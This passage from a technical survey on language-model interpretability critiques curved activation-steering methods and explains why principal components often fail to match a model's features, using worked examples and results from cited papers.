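On average, the straight path has 2.8 times the energy of the curved one. But for weekdays and months, both paths produce outputs close to natural ones in absolute terms. This is probably because the straight path's output stays near one endpoint and then jumps to the other, and both endpoints are natural. Wurgaft and colleagues call this jump "teleportation". Along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moves through Tuesday and then Wednesday. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens have a higher combined probability than any single answer.

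The curve passes through the Tuesday and Wednesday means by construction, which makes the order of the intermediate answers less impressive. A good control would be a chain of straight segments joining the Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday means in order. On the ideal circle, this chain is never more than 0.1 from the arc. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from passing through the means in order rather than from the curve itself.

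The two conditions also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The curved path overwrote 64 components, while the straight path replaced the entire activation. This shouldn't matter for weekdays (49 prompts) or letters (48 prompts), because activations from so few prompts vary along at most 48 directions, and the 64 components contain all of that variation. For months and ages, some variation can remain outside the 64 components, so the comparison may mix the effect of the path with the effect of replacing more of the activation.

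Before intervening, Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve. The correlations were 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, 0.999 for letters and 0.999 for ages. With straight-line distances between activations, they fell to 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36 respectively. The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem. Distance along an open curve is the sum of the steps between points, so two curves through the same sequence will give almost proportional distances if the steps along each are roughly equal. The steering results don't have this problem, but the distance correlation could be high even for a shuffled alphabet, which would make a useful control.

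### Starting from the outputs

The reverse experiment tests whether activations optimised to produce natural outputs follow the activation curve. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 target distributions along the output curve between two answers, then searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce them. The path was a spline with ten adjustable control points in the space of the first 32 principal components. It began as a straight line, and an optimiser adjusted it to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets.

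The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve, although the optimiser never used it. On a score where 1 means that a path lies exactly on the curve, they compare with the straight line as follows:

| Task | Optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's outputs, but other paths may also produce natural outputs. Since there are only eight output probabilities and thousands of activation coordinates, many different activations must give nearly the same output. For every task except weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty on unusual vector lengths, because the optimiser could otherwise take a shortcut through very long activations. The score also leaves out any deviation in directions along which the activation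 curve barely extends.

### Surfaces and a video model

Some concepts need more than one coordinate. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk on it. They fitted a smooth surface through the mean activations for the 25 nodes, using the true grid coordinates. Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the model's predictions horizontally without changing their vertical position, and steering along the other moved them vertically without changing their horizontal position. Steering along the straight path again made the predictions jump between the endpoints.

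The weekday circle is part of a larger shape. Wurgaft and colleagues extended the increments to 20 in Llama-3.1-70B and averaged the activations in groups of five increments. The means formed a series of circles arranged in a curved cylinder. A single circle averages over the cylinder's second dimension, the size of the increment. Moving around a circle still produced the days in order for the first three groups, but the model's answers became less certain as the increments grew.

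They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car trying to escape from a valley. As the car's position changes, the network's activations move along a curve that folds back, so the left wall and the goal on the right are close together in activation space. Following a straight path between two positions produced frames with a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while following the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. These frames are more convincing evidence than the numerical agreement between activations and outputs, which is partly a result of calculating the "output distribution" over positions from the activation's distances to the means for each position.

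### Learning the geometry without labelled means

The spline requires labelled means and a known order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replace both with an autoencoder, which compresses activations and reconstructs them. They train its encoder so that distances between compressed activations match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. If $J$ is the encoder's matrix of derivatives, the length of a path is

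$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot{x}^T (J^TJ + \varepsilon I)\,\dot{x}}\;dt.$$

The method measures the length of a movement by how much it changes the output, plus a small term $\varepsilon$ for moving at all. It then uses the shortest path under this measure, called a geodesic. The prompts don't need labels, but the researcher has to supply the list of possible answers.

Oozeer and colleagues used the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The energies below are on a different scale from those in the earlier table. The bottom rows give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

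| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy, straight | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, autoencoder | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target probability, straight or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Target probability, autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The spline has almost no advantage over the straight line here. Both paths overwrote the same 64 components, so this seems to be the fair comparison that the earlier experiment lacked on months and ages, but neither path steered the model properly. At the end of a weekday path, for instance, the target day had a probability of only 5%. This is possibly because Oozeer and colleagues used 21 wordings of each weekday question. With that much extra variation, overwriting 64 components may leave enough of the original activation in place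 to preserve the original answer. The result shows that the spline's success depends on how much of the activation the chosen subspace contains, but I wouldn't treat it as a failed replication.

The autoencoder's advantage has a similar problem, because its path replaced the full activation. Versions that operated in 64 components had essentially no effect on the model in any of the 22 combinations of encoder and task. The comparison still needs a straight path that also replaces the full activation, which Oozeer and colleagues name as a follow-up. For the weekday task, they also computed the path using derivatives of the model itself instead of the encoder. The two paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This is reassuring about the encoder, but any two nearly straight paths would agree just as well.

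For letters and ages, the autoencoder's path was less natural than either baseline. It also visited only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline, so a path can reach the target without passing through most of the answers in between.

### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use a curved version of PCA called polynomial kernel PCA. It runs PCA on products of the coordinates as well as on the coordinates themselves. In two dimensions, a degree-2 polynomial adds $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. The circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$ then satisfies a linear equation, so it lies in a flat subspace of the enlarged space. With thousands of coordinates there are far too many products to list, but the method only needs

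$$k(x,y) = (x^Ty + \gamma)^p$$

for pairs of activations. Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $p$ is 2 or 3. With $p = 1$ the method reduces to ordinary PCA.

The researcher needs examples of two classes, such as answers that seek power and answers that don't. Let $\phi$ map an activation to its leading kernel components, let $\psi$ be an approximate map back, and let $z$ be the unit vector between the class means in the kernel components. The steered activation is

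$$x' = x + \psi(\phi(x) + \alpha z) - \psi(\phi(x)).$$

The last term, $x - \psi(\phi(x))$, is the part of the activation that the kernel components can't reconstruct. The method adds this residual back after steering, so setting $\alpha = 0$ returns the original activation. An anchored path similarly preserves the coordinates it doesn't rotate. As $\alpha$ grows, the activation can follow a curve, and unlike in straight steering, the direction and size of the change depend on the starting activation.

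Raval and colleagues first tested the curved method on artificial data, with two classes on patches of a sphere. It performed similarly to the straight method when the sphere was large and its surface therefore nearly flat. On small spheres, the straight method moved points well off the surface, and at the highest curvatures the curved method moved them only about a third as far off.

The results on language models are more mixed than the paper's claim that the method "consistently outperforms" straight steering. Across eight traits in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the curved method won ten comparisons, lost five and tied one. In Phi, it raised the probability of choosing the corrigible answer, which accepts human correction, by 93 percentage points, while straight steering raised it by 2. In Llama, it raised a 100-point rudeness score by 26, while straight steering raised it by 86. These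 scores measure how strongly the trait appears, not whether the activations stayed in a natural region.

To show that activation space is curved, Raval and colleagues also trained autoencoders and compared the length of the shortest path between two points, according to the decoder, with the straight-line distance between them in the compressed space. They interpret ratios well above 1 as curvature. But a flat decoder that stretches every distance tenfold would give a ratio of 10, so the ratios are weak evidence unless the two scales match.

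As a more practical diagnostic, they suggest checking whether the method takes larger steps for activations further from their paired target. The correlation between step size and distance was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, the three traits with the clearest gains in Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where the straight method did better. With only eight traits, this evidence is suggestive at best.

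### PersonaManifold

A researcher can also derive the path from the data. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected about 2,000 descriptions of personas, from ordinary professionals to literary characters. A model answered 40 questions as each persona, and each persona was represented by the model's average activation minus its average with no persona. PCA reduced these points to 200–500 dimensions while keeping 99% of the variance.

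Xu and colleagues then linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the length of each link in local standard deviations, using a covariance estimated from those neighbours. They found the shortest chain of links between two personas, smoothed it with a spline, and used ten intermediate points on the resulting curve to steer.

PersonaManifold's link lengths are local Mahalanobis distances, so its path is closely related to the contour path, but it minimises the distance travelled instead of fixing the distance from the mean. The shortest path bends only because the covariance varies from place to place and links don't cross empty regions.

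One of their tests separates these effects. Given a persona, a second one that behaves similarly and a third that behaves differently, a good distance should put the similar one closer. Chance is 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measures scored as follows:

| Distance measure | Correct triplets |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary distance | 62.1% |
| Global Mahalanobis distance | 64.3% |
| Shortest chain, ordinary link lengths | 65.8% |
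| Shortest chain, local Mahalanobis link lengths | 68.2% |

The global covariance therefore captures about a third of the total improvement. This supports using Mahalanobis distance, but it doesn't test a contour path.

For steering, the smoothed chain's advantage over the straight path depends on the pair of personas. Xu and colleagues ranked pairs by the ratio of chain distance to ordinary distance. In Llama, for the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios, the coherence of the intermediate personas was 0.58 on the straight path and 0.72 on the smoothed chain. Personality scores moved in the right direction on 52% of steps on the straight path and 69% on the smoothed chain. For the quarter with the lowest ratios, all methods performed about equally. Human raters gave the smoothed chain an average of 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight path 3.41.

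A third score, for how close the intermediate points stay to real personas, uses the same distance that defines the path, so it favours the method. The ranking of pairs is also hard to interpret because one distance is in local standard deviations and the other is in activation units. A high ratio may only mean that two personas differ along a direction with little variance. The neighbourhoods aren't very local either, since each one in Llama contains about 110 of the 2,000 points.

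An unsmoothed version of the chain, similar to the control suggested for weekdays, scored 0.67 for coherence and 0.58 for correct movement. It achieved more than half of the smoothed chain's improvement in coherence but only about a third of its improvement in movement. Visiting real points in a sensible order helps, and smoothing helps further.

The method doesn't need a label for each persona, but it does use some supervision. Xu and colleagues chose the layer using behavioural triplets from 200 held-out personas.

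### Learned flows

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network to produce the path directly. At each step it looks at the current activation and a description of the desired concept, then outputs the next movement:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v\!\left(x_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right).$$

Here $c$ is the description, $N$ is the number of steps, and $T$ controls the strength. If $v$ were the same everywhere, this would be ordinary straight steering. Training requires example responses for about 16,000 concepts and rewards the model for producing those responses.

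On a benchmark that combines the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency into a score from 0 to 2, the method scored 1.03 with Gemma-2-2B on concepts from its training set. Adding the difference between two mean activations scored 0.18. On new concepts, the method scored 1.02 with three steps and 0.84 with one. The first steps of the learned paths point in quite different directions from the later ones, which are fairly parallel, so the paths bend early and then run nearly straight.

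This is weak evidence about the shape of natural activations, because nothing in the training keeps the path near them. The bend could simply be an effective way to change the output. Jin and colleagues didn't compare their method with the other curved paths, and none of these five papers' experiments include a contour path.

### What a fitted curve costs

A contour path needs only a mean and a covariance. Depending on the method, the alternatives need labelled answers in a known order, a list of possible answers, two labelled classes, thousands of personas or thousands of described concepts. So it makes sense to run the checks on the ellipse first and fit a curve only where the ellipse fails them.

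The result can also be determined by how many components the researcher keeps, whether the curve closes, and how closely it follows the class means. Wurgaft and colleagues make the curve pass through every mean exactly, but in the letters task each mean averages only about two prompts, so some of the bends are probably noise. One check is to leave out an answer, refit the curve, and measure how far it passes from the missing mean. This works better for months and ages than for weekdays, because removing one weekday leaves a gap of more than 100 degrees.

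Curved paths work best on tasks where the answers have a familiar order, as days, months, letters and ages do, and where the model gives the answer in its next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as refusal and sycophancy may be different, because they have no obvious sequence of values to fit a curve through and their effect is spread over a whole response. The closest evidence on such concepts comes from the open-ended traits in the Curveball experiments. For humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, the curved method won three of the eight comparisons, lost four and tied one.

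## Why a principal direction can differ from a feature

PCA uses only the activation covariance, and very different sets of features can produce the same covariance.

Suppose the model does hold its features as directions, so each activation is

$$x = m + \sum_i s_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the strengths $s_i$ are uncorrelated with variance 1. (A feature that varies more has a longer $f_i$.) If the $f_i$ are the columns of a matrix $F$, the covariance is $C = FF^T$. For any rotation matrix $Q$,

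$$(FQ)(FQ)^T = FQQ^TF^T = FF^T = C,$$

so the columns of $FQ$ are another set of candidate features that fits the covariance equally well. PCA picks a set whose columns are perpendicular. This gives convenient coordinates, but nothing forces a model's features to be perpendicular.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate the problem with three two-dimensional datasets that have the same principal components: a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of Gaussian clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

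### Features at an angle

Take two independent features of variance 1, along $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. They are 53.1 degrees apart, and their covariance is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, with principal directions along $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. The first direction explains 80% of the variance and lies 26.6 degrees from both features. Both features would be strong in most of the texts with the highest coordinates along it, and a researcher who read those texts might give the mixture its own name.

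Unequal variances bring only the first component close to a feature. If the first feature has variance 9 instead of 1, the first component lies 3.1 degrees from it. But the second component has to be perpendicular to the first, which leaves it 40 degrees from the weaker feature. More data won't fix this, because even the principal components of the true covariance differ from the features by these angles.

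Correlation between the features' strengths causes a similar error even when the features are perpendicular. If the strengths have variances of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.21, the principal directions are 15.5 degrees away from the features. If the variances are equal, any correlation puts them 45 degrees away, as with the cat and car features earlier.

The direction that carries a feature can also differ from the direction used to read it. To recover $s_1$ from an activation in the first example, a later layer needs a vector whose dot product is 1 with $f_1$ and 0 with $f_2$. That vector is $(1, -0.75)$, which is 36.9 degrees from $f_1$ and isn't a principal direction either. This may partly explain why Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for steering.

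Labelling the ellipse's axes as features is a bigger problem than the ellipse itself. In this example, a mean-centred contour path with $r = 1$ passes exactly through both features, $(1, 0)$ at 45 degrees and $(0.6, 0.8)$ at 315 degrees. So a path built from the wrong axes can still pass through both features, but not at the angles where someone would look for them.

### Equal variances and superposition

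Suppose that two perpendicular features are independent and that each has a strength of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The activations lie at the four corners of a square, and the two features are visible in a plot. But the covariance is the identity matrix, so sampling noise alone determines which axes PCA returns.

Superposition makes things worse because there are more features than PCA can return. Three independent features of variance 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, give

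$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \frac14\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ \sqrt3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&\sqrt3\end{pmatrix} + \frac14\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ -\sqrt3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&-\sqrt3\end{pmatrix} = 1.5\,I.$$

Suppose three uncorrelated features with unit variance point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Their covariance is $1.5\,I$, so the variance is the same in every direction and PCA returns two arbitrary perpendicular axes. If one axis happens to line up with a feature, the other is 30 degrees from the nearest feature. Five such features arranged in a pentagon, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, give $2.5\,I$. Two perpendicular features, three evenly spaced features and five evenly spaced features have the same covariance apart from its scale, so we can't tell from the covariance how many features there are.

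### Rare features and weakly represented features

A feature of size 5 that is present in 0.1% of inputs has a variance of

$$0.001 \times 0.999 \times 25 \approx 0.025.$$

Suppose a feature contributes a variance of 0.025 along its direction, and everything else contributes a variance of 1 in every direction. The total variance along the feature's direction is then 1.025, so principal component analysis will rank any direction with even slightly more variance above it.

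Yet the feature is easy to detect when it occurs, because it is clear in the tail of the distribution even though it barely affects the variance. If the other variation is Gaussian, flagging every activation with a coordinate above 4 along the feature catches 84% of the inputs that have the feature, and about 96% of the flagged inputs have it.

A feature's variance can also depend on its complexity. Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, discusses evidence that networks may represent simple, linear features more strongly and consistently than complex, highly nonlinear ones. If so, PCA gives a biased picture of what the network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests, more speculatively, that if brains have the same bias, the most interesting signals may lie in low-variance components that common analyses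 neglect. Dropping the last few per cent of a model's variance as noise could likewise discard important signals.

### Features held in distance from the centre

Some features may not correspond to any direction. Suppose activations in a plane lie at distance 1 from the centre when a property is present and at distance 3 when it is absent, with every angle equally likely. Both groups have the same mean, so the difference between their means gives no direction. Both groups are also symmetric along any line through the centre, so ranking activations by their position on that line separates the groups no better than chance, even though distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

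If the two groups are equally common, the pooled covariance is $2.5\,I$, and the groups lie at Mahalanobis distances of 0.63 and 1.90. A contour path stays at a constant distance, so it can make a full circuit without changing the property. A researcher who sees this flat response might wrongly conclude that the plane contains nothing of interest.

A small text classifier from a 2026 interpretability puzzle has a feature of roughly this kind. It labels short texts for eight properties, including whether they mention food or a country. A linear classifier using the 64 coordinates of a hidden layer detected seven of the labels with AUC scores of at least 0.995 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the eighth, "country", it scored 0.487, while a small nonlinear classifier scored 0.987.

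In a plot of the leading principal components, the texts that mentioned a country clustered near the centre and the others were more spread out. But a simple sphere didn't explain the label, because activation length alone scored only 0.79. A quadratic function of the first two components scored 0.86, and one using eight scored 0.973. Almost all the information came from a single axis, which had a cosine of 0.87 with the "food" direction.

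The network used one axis for both labels. The sign of the coordinate along the food direction indicated "food", and a value close to zero indicated "country", whatever the sign. The square of that coordinate detected "country" with a score of 0.976. All four combinations of the two labels were about equally common, so this wasn't caused by countries and food tending to occur together.

How a contour path affects "country" therefore depends on the plane it lies in. A rotation perpendicular to the food axis should not change either label. In a plane that contains the axis, the coordinate along that axis crosses zero twice during a full turn, so the rotation could switch "country" on and off even though the Mahalanobis distance stays constant. Varying the radius at a fixed angle would be a useful extra experiment.

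This one small network shows that such features are possible, but not that they are common. Aparin and Gaintseva's classifiers got little information from activation length alone. But length is only one kind of distance, and it wasn't enough to explain the label in the puzzle either.

The arrangement can also be more complex than a band around zero. When the puzzle's solver retrained the network to keep a linear classifier from detecting "country", the country texts formed two clumps with the other texts between them. The linear classifier scored 0.52, but a nonlinear classifier still scored 0.97.

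### Waves and loops from smooth sequences

PCA can also produce curves from data that contain no such pattern. This happens when activations come in a sequence and neighbouring ones are similar, as they may be for one token across layers, successive tokens in a passage, or checkpoints during training.

The simplest case is a random walk, which adds an independent random step to its position each time:

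$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derive its principal components for a long walk with far more dimensions than steps. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two positions depends almost entirely on how many steps they share. After centring, the matrix of these dot products has cosines as its eigenvectors. At step $t$ of $n$, the coordinate along component $k$ and that component's share of the variance are

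$$c_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. The first moves steadily from one end of its range to the other, and the second moves in one direction and then returns. Plotted against each other, the first and second give a parabola, the first and third give an S-shaped curve, and the second and third give a curve that crosses itself.

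Curves of this kind, which combine two sinusoids, are called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with the formula. Even in shorter simulated walks of 250 steps, the effect begins to show at 25 dimensions and is unmistakable at 500.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a network's weights during training, not its activations. The weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, followed almost the same curves as a random walk, except for extra variance along the first component. Like those weights, the residual stream is a running sum, so a random walk is a sensible comparison for plots across layers. A random walk would produce a first component that rises with depth and a second that peaks in the middle layers, so these curves don't by themselves show that one process builds up gradually while another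 is active only halfway through.

The pattern fades if something keeps pulling the walk back towards the centre. In a simulation of 1,000 steps, the curves became unrecognisable when each step first reduced the current position by 10%.

Random steps aren't necessary to produce these waves either. According to Dyer and Kording, Shinn showed in 2023 that PCA produces similar waves from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from short signals that occur with slightly different timing. Shinn called these waves phantom oscillations.

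The effect of timing has a short explanation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose many neurons respond with the same bump-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its response is

$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

Suppose several coordinates carry the same bump-shaped signal $z$, each shifted slightly in time. PCA finds one component shaped like $z$ and a second shaped like its derivative $z'$, which rises and then dips, even though there is only one signal. If the bump is Gaussian and the shifts have a standard deviation one fifth of its width, the second component has about 2% as much variance as the first. A language model could produce the same effect if several coordinates responded to the same phrase a token or two apart.

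Methods designed to find rotations can be even more misleading. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* describes a simulation in which each neuron responded 1 millisecond after the previous one. When there were two groups of trials that started at different times, jPCA, a relative of PCA, produced circles from this simple wave.

A closed loop can come directly from a pattern of similarities. Imagine vectors for the four seasons, each with a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the season on either side, and 0.2 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix of dot products is

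$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Centring removes the constant eigenvector. The next two eigenvectors are $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, both with eigenvalue 0.8, so the seasons appear in order around a circle when plotted on these two components. The two components explain 89% of the variance, although the only input was that nearby seasons are more similar than distant ones.

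Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found this pattern in real text. How often the names of two months appear together depends mainly on the time between the months. Karkada and colleagues prove that this makes word embeddings, which are vectors a simple model learns from co-occurrences alone, vary sinusoidally along each principal component. The lowest frequency produces the circle, and higher frequencies add ripples. Their predicted curves closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model.

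Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle at moderate embedding dimensions after all sentences that mention two months are removed. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, which still place each month near its neighbours.

### Shuffled and simulated controls

A useful control for a wave or loop has to preserve the smoothness of the data while removing the structure the researcher wants to test. Shuffling the order of the activations before PCA doesn't change the principal directions or explained variances, because the covariance doesn't depend on order.

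Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the correlations between coordinates, so the resulting eigenvalues show what to expect if there were none. But it also destroys the smoothness of the path. Passing this test therefore rules out unrelated coordinates but not a random walk, whose first component explains far more variance than the first component of the shuffled data.

It is better to simulate walks with the same step sizes. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on compressing tokens, takes the lengths of the steps in each observed trajectory, puts them in random order, and gives each step a random direction. It then counts the components needed to explain 99% of the variance:

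| Model size or name | Observed trajectories | Simulated walks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 135 million parameters | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| 360 million parameters | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the apparent simplicity in the smaller models would also appear in a random walk. Llama's trajectories, by contrast, take up more dimensions than simulated random walks do. Both findings depend on comparing the observed numbers with the simulations.

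Another control is to estimate the directions from one trajectory and project a different trajectory onto them. In 10,000 dimensions, the first principal direction of a random walk explains about 61% of that walk's variance, but on average only about 0.01% of an independent walk's variance if the steps have no preferred direction. A direction that also explains much of the variance in new trajectories is therefore not just an artefact of one path, although it could still reflect something common to all the texts.

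The components' frequencies can also help show whether a curve is a phantom oscillation, which smoothness in the data alone can produce. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component of a phantom oscillation usually has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. In the paper's network, trained on nuclear physics data, the first two components instead separated even and odd proton numbers. Alternating between even and odd is the fastest possible oscillation in a sequence of whole numbers, so it shouldn't appear so early if the components reflected only smoothness.

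Evidence from outside a PCA plot is often more persuasive than the plot alone. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of models at different stages of training. It treats a trend in the plot as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar inputs follows a matching trend.

*Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* finds horseshoe shapes when gene activity changes gradually across an ordered set of cells, but not in simulated data made of separate blocks. The horseshoe is therefore reasonable evidence that the data have a gradual order, but not that the second component is a separate biological process.

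The same distinction applies to the weekday circle. Seven points placed at random around a circle have a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order, whether clockwise or counterclockwise. The order is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, but it could come from the model's training text, and it doesn't by itself show that the model uses two separate coordinates.

### Structure in the data or in the model

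A real pattern in the activations may play no part in the model's computation. Suppose a network receives two inputs that always satisfy $y = x^2$, but it computes $x + y$ without using that relationship. Its activations will lie along a curve, which a researcher can describe very accurately. If the same network receives unrelated values of $x$ and $y$, the curve disappears, although the weights haven't changed.

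A principal direction can explain most of the variance and still have no effect on the next layer. In the worked example with eigenvalues 8 and 2, if the next layer depends only on $x_1 - x_2$, it uses only the direction that explains 20% of the variance, and the direction that explains 80% has no effect on it.

Principal directions can also reflect by-products of a computation rather than its result. For example, a layer might approximate $x^2$ with ten neurons that each start responding at a different value of $x$. The output is a weighted sum of the ten, so only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects it. The activations can still vary a lot along the nine perpendicular directions. PCA doesn't use the output weights, so it can't identify the direction that affects the output. A larger layer might run thousands of these calculations on overlapping groups of neurons, which would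 make the by-products very hard to separate from the results.

Lampinen gives a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The stored values look unrelated to the quantities they encode, but the computation is orderly. This shows how much a system's representations can differ from its computation in principle, but it doesn't show that trained networks do anything like it.

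These examples make a strong case against identifying features from activation statistics alone. One good reply is that activations are still the right place to start, because a layer's activations contain all the information it passes on. Another is that they may give people a readable description even if the model divides the concepts up differently. But the original neuron coordinates contain the same information, so completeness is no reason to prefer principal directions or any other new axes. The reason has to be that the new axes are easier to read or match the computation more closely.

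Another reply is that interventions can distinguish structure the model uses from structure it doesn't. An intervention would show that the model doesn't use the unused direction in the $x_1 - x_2$ example. Interventions are less good at distinguishing a feature's direction from one that is merely close to it. In the example with features 53.1 degrees apart, a step of length 1 along the first principal direction raises both feature strengths by 0.56, so the model may well respond even though the direction mixes the two features.

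Using more of the network's structure helps only if the method uses it correctly. In the layer that approximates $x^2$, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons points along the useful direction for every input. Comparing activations from two layers is less reliable, because if a layer merely rotates the $y = x^2$ curve, the curve will appear in both sets of activations whether or not the model uses it.

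Weights alone wouldn't be enough either. They can show that a classifier separates two groups, but identifying the groups requires inputs. So activation statistics need support from other evidence, but even proponents of the argument don't claim that these statistics are useless.

Where a pattern comes from and whether a model uses it are separate questions, because a model can learn a shape from its training data and then compute with it. For example, Karkada and colleagues trace the month circle to statistics of language, but they also cite work suggesting that circular representations help models answer questions such as which month comes five months after November.

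### When PCA does recover features

PCA recovers features under fairly simple conditions. The feature directions have to be perpendicular, their strengths uncorrelated, and their variances different from one another. If the $f_i$ now have length 1 and feature $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, then

$$C = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 f_if_i^T + \tau^2 I,$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of noise that is equal in all directions. Multiplying by any one feature gives

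$$Cf_j = (\sigma_j^2 + \tau^2)f_j,$$

so each feature is exactly a principal direction.

Noise of this kind makes the true principal directions harder to estimate but doesn't move them, unlike noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. For example, if features along the two axes have variances of 4 and 2, adding noise of variance 2 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ turns the principal directions by 22.5 degrees.

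The covariance can't confirm that these conditions hold, because PCA returns perpendicular directions with uncorrelated coordinates whatever the features are. Distinct eigenvalues show only that these directions are well defined.

Other methods can find different features because they make different assumptions. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that feature strengths are independent, a stricter condition than being uncorrelated, but it doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular. SAEs assume that only a few features are active at once.

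| Method | Feature directions | Feature strengths | Most features it can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular | Uncorrelated, with different variances | One per dimension |
| Standard ICA | None is a combination of the others | Independent, at most one of them Gaussian | One per dimension |
| SAE | Need not be perpendicular | Mostly zero | Size of the dictionary |

ICA usually begins by whitening the activations. In the example with $f_1 = (1,0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6,0.8)$, this makes the two features perpendicular, but they lie 45 degrees from the principal axes. The remaining task is to find the right rotation. Suppose each strength is either $+1$ or $-1$. At an angle $\theta$ from one of the features, the average fourth power of the whitened coordinate is

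$$1 + \sin^2 2\theta.$$

The average fourth power is 1 along the features and 2 along the principal directions, so minimising it finds the features exactly, apart from their order, sign and size. If the strengths were Gaussian, the average would be 3 in every direction and ICA could not find the features.

The rare feature from earlier is also easier to find with ICA. It adds only 2.5% to the variance along its direction, but it raises the average fourth power about 20% above that of a Gaussian with the same variance. But ICA assumes that features are independent, which is false for features such as cat and car if they tend to occur together. Standard ICA also can't return three features from a plane.

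An SAE can find all three feature directions if the features are rarely active together. If their strengths are also never negative, most activations lie on three rays from a common point. A dictionary with one direction per ray describes each of these activations with one weight, whereas two perpendicular axes would usually need two. The assumption of sparse activity is less suitable for features that are always active, or for activations along a curve, which an SAE may cut into hundreds of short segments.

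Even when activations are sparse, the sparsest description may not match the features the model uses. Suppose a model stores colour and shape along perpendicular directions of length 1, and later layers read them separately. An SAE can describe a blue square using "blue" and "square" with weights of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. Or it can use a single "blue square" direction with a weight of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If there are few enough colours and shapes for the dictionary to hold every combination, the combined directions get the lower penalty. The activations would be the same if later layers read "blue square" as one feature.

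## Testing whether the model responds to a principal direction

Activation statistics can't show which directions a model uses, so the next step is to change an activation along a principal direction, run the remaining layers, and measure the change in output. It is hard to attribute that change to the particular direction, because almost any large enough change to an activation will alter the output.

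### Reading a property and using it

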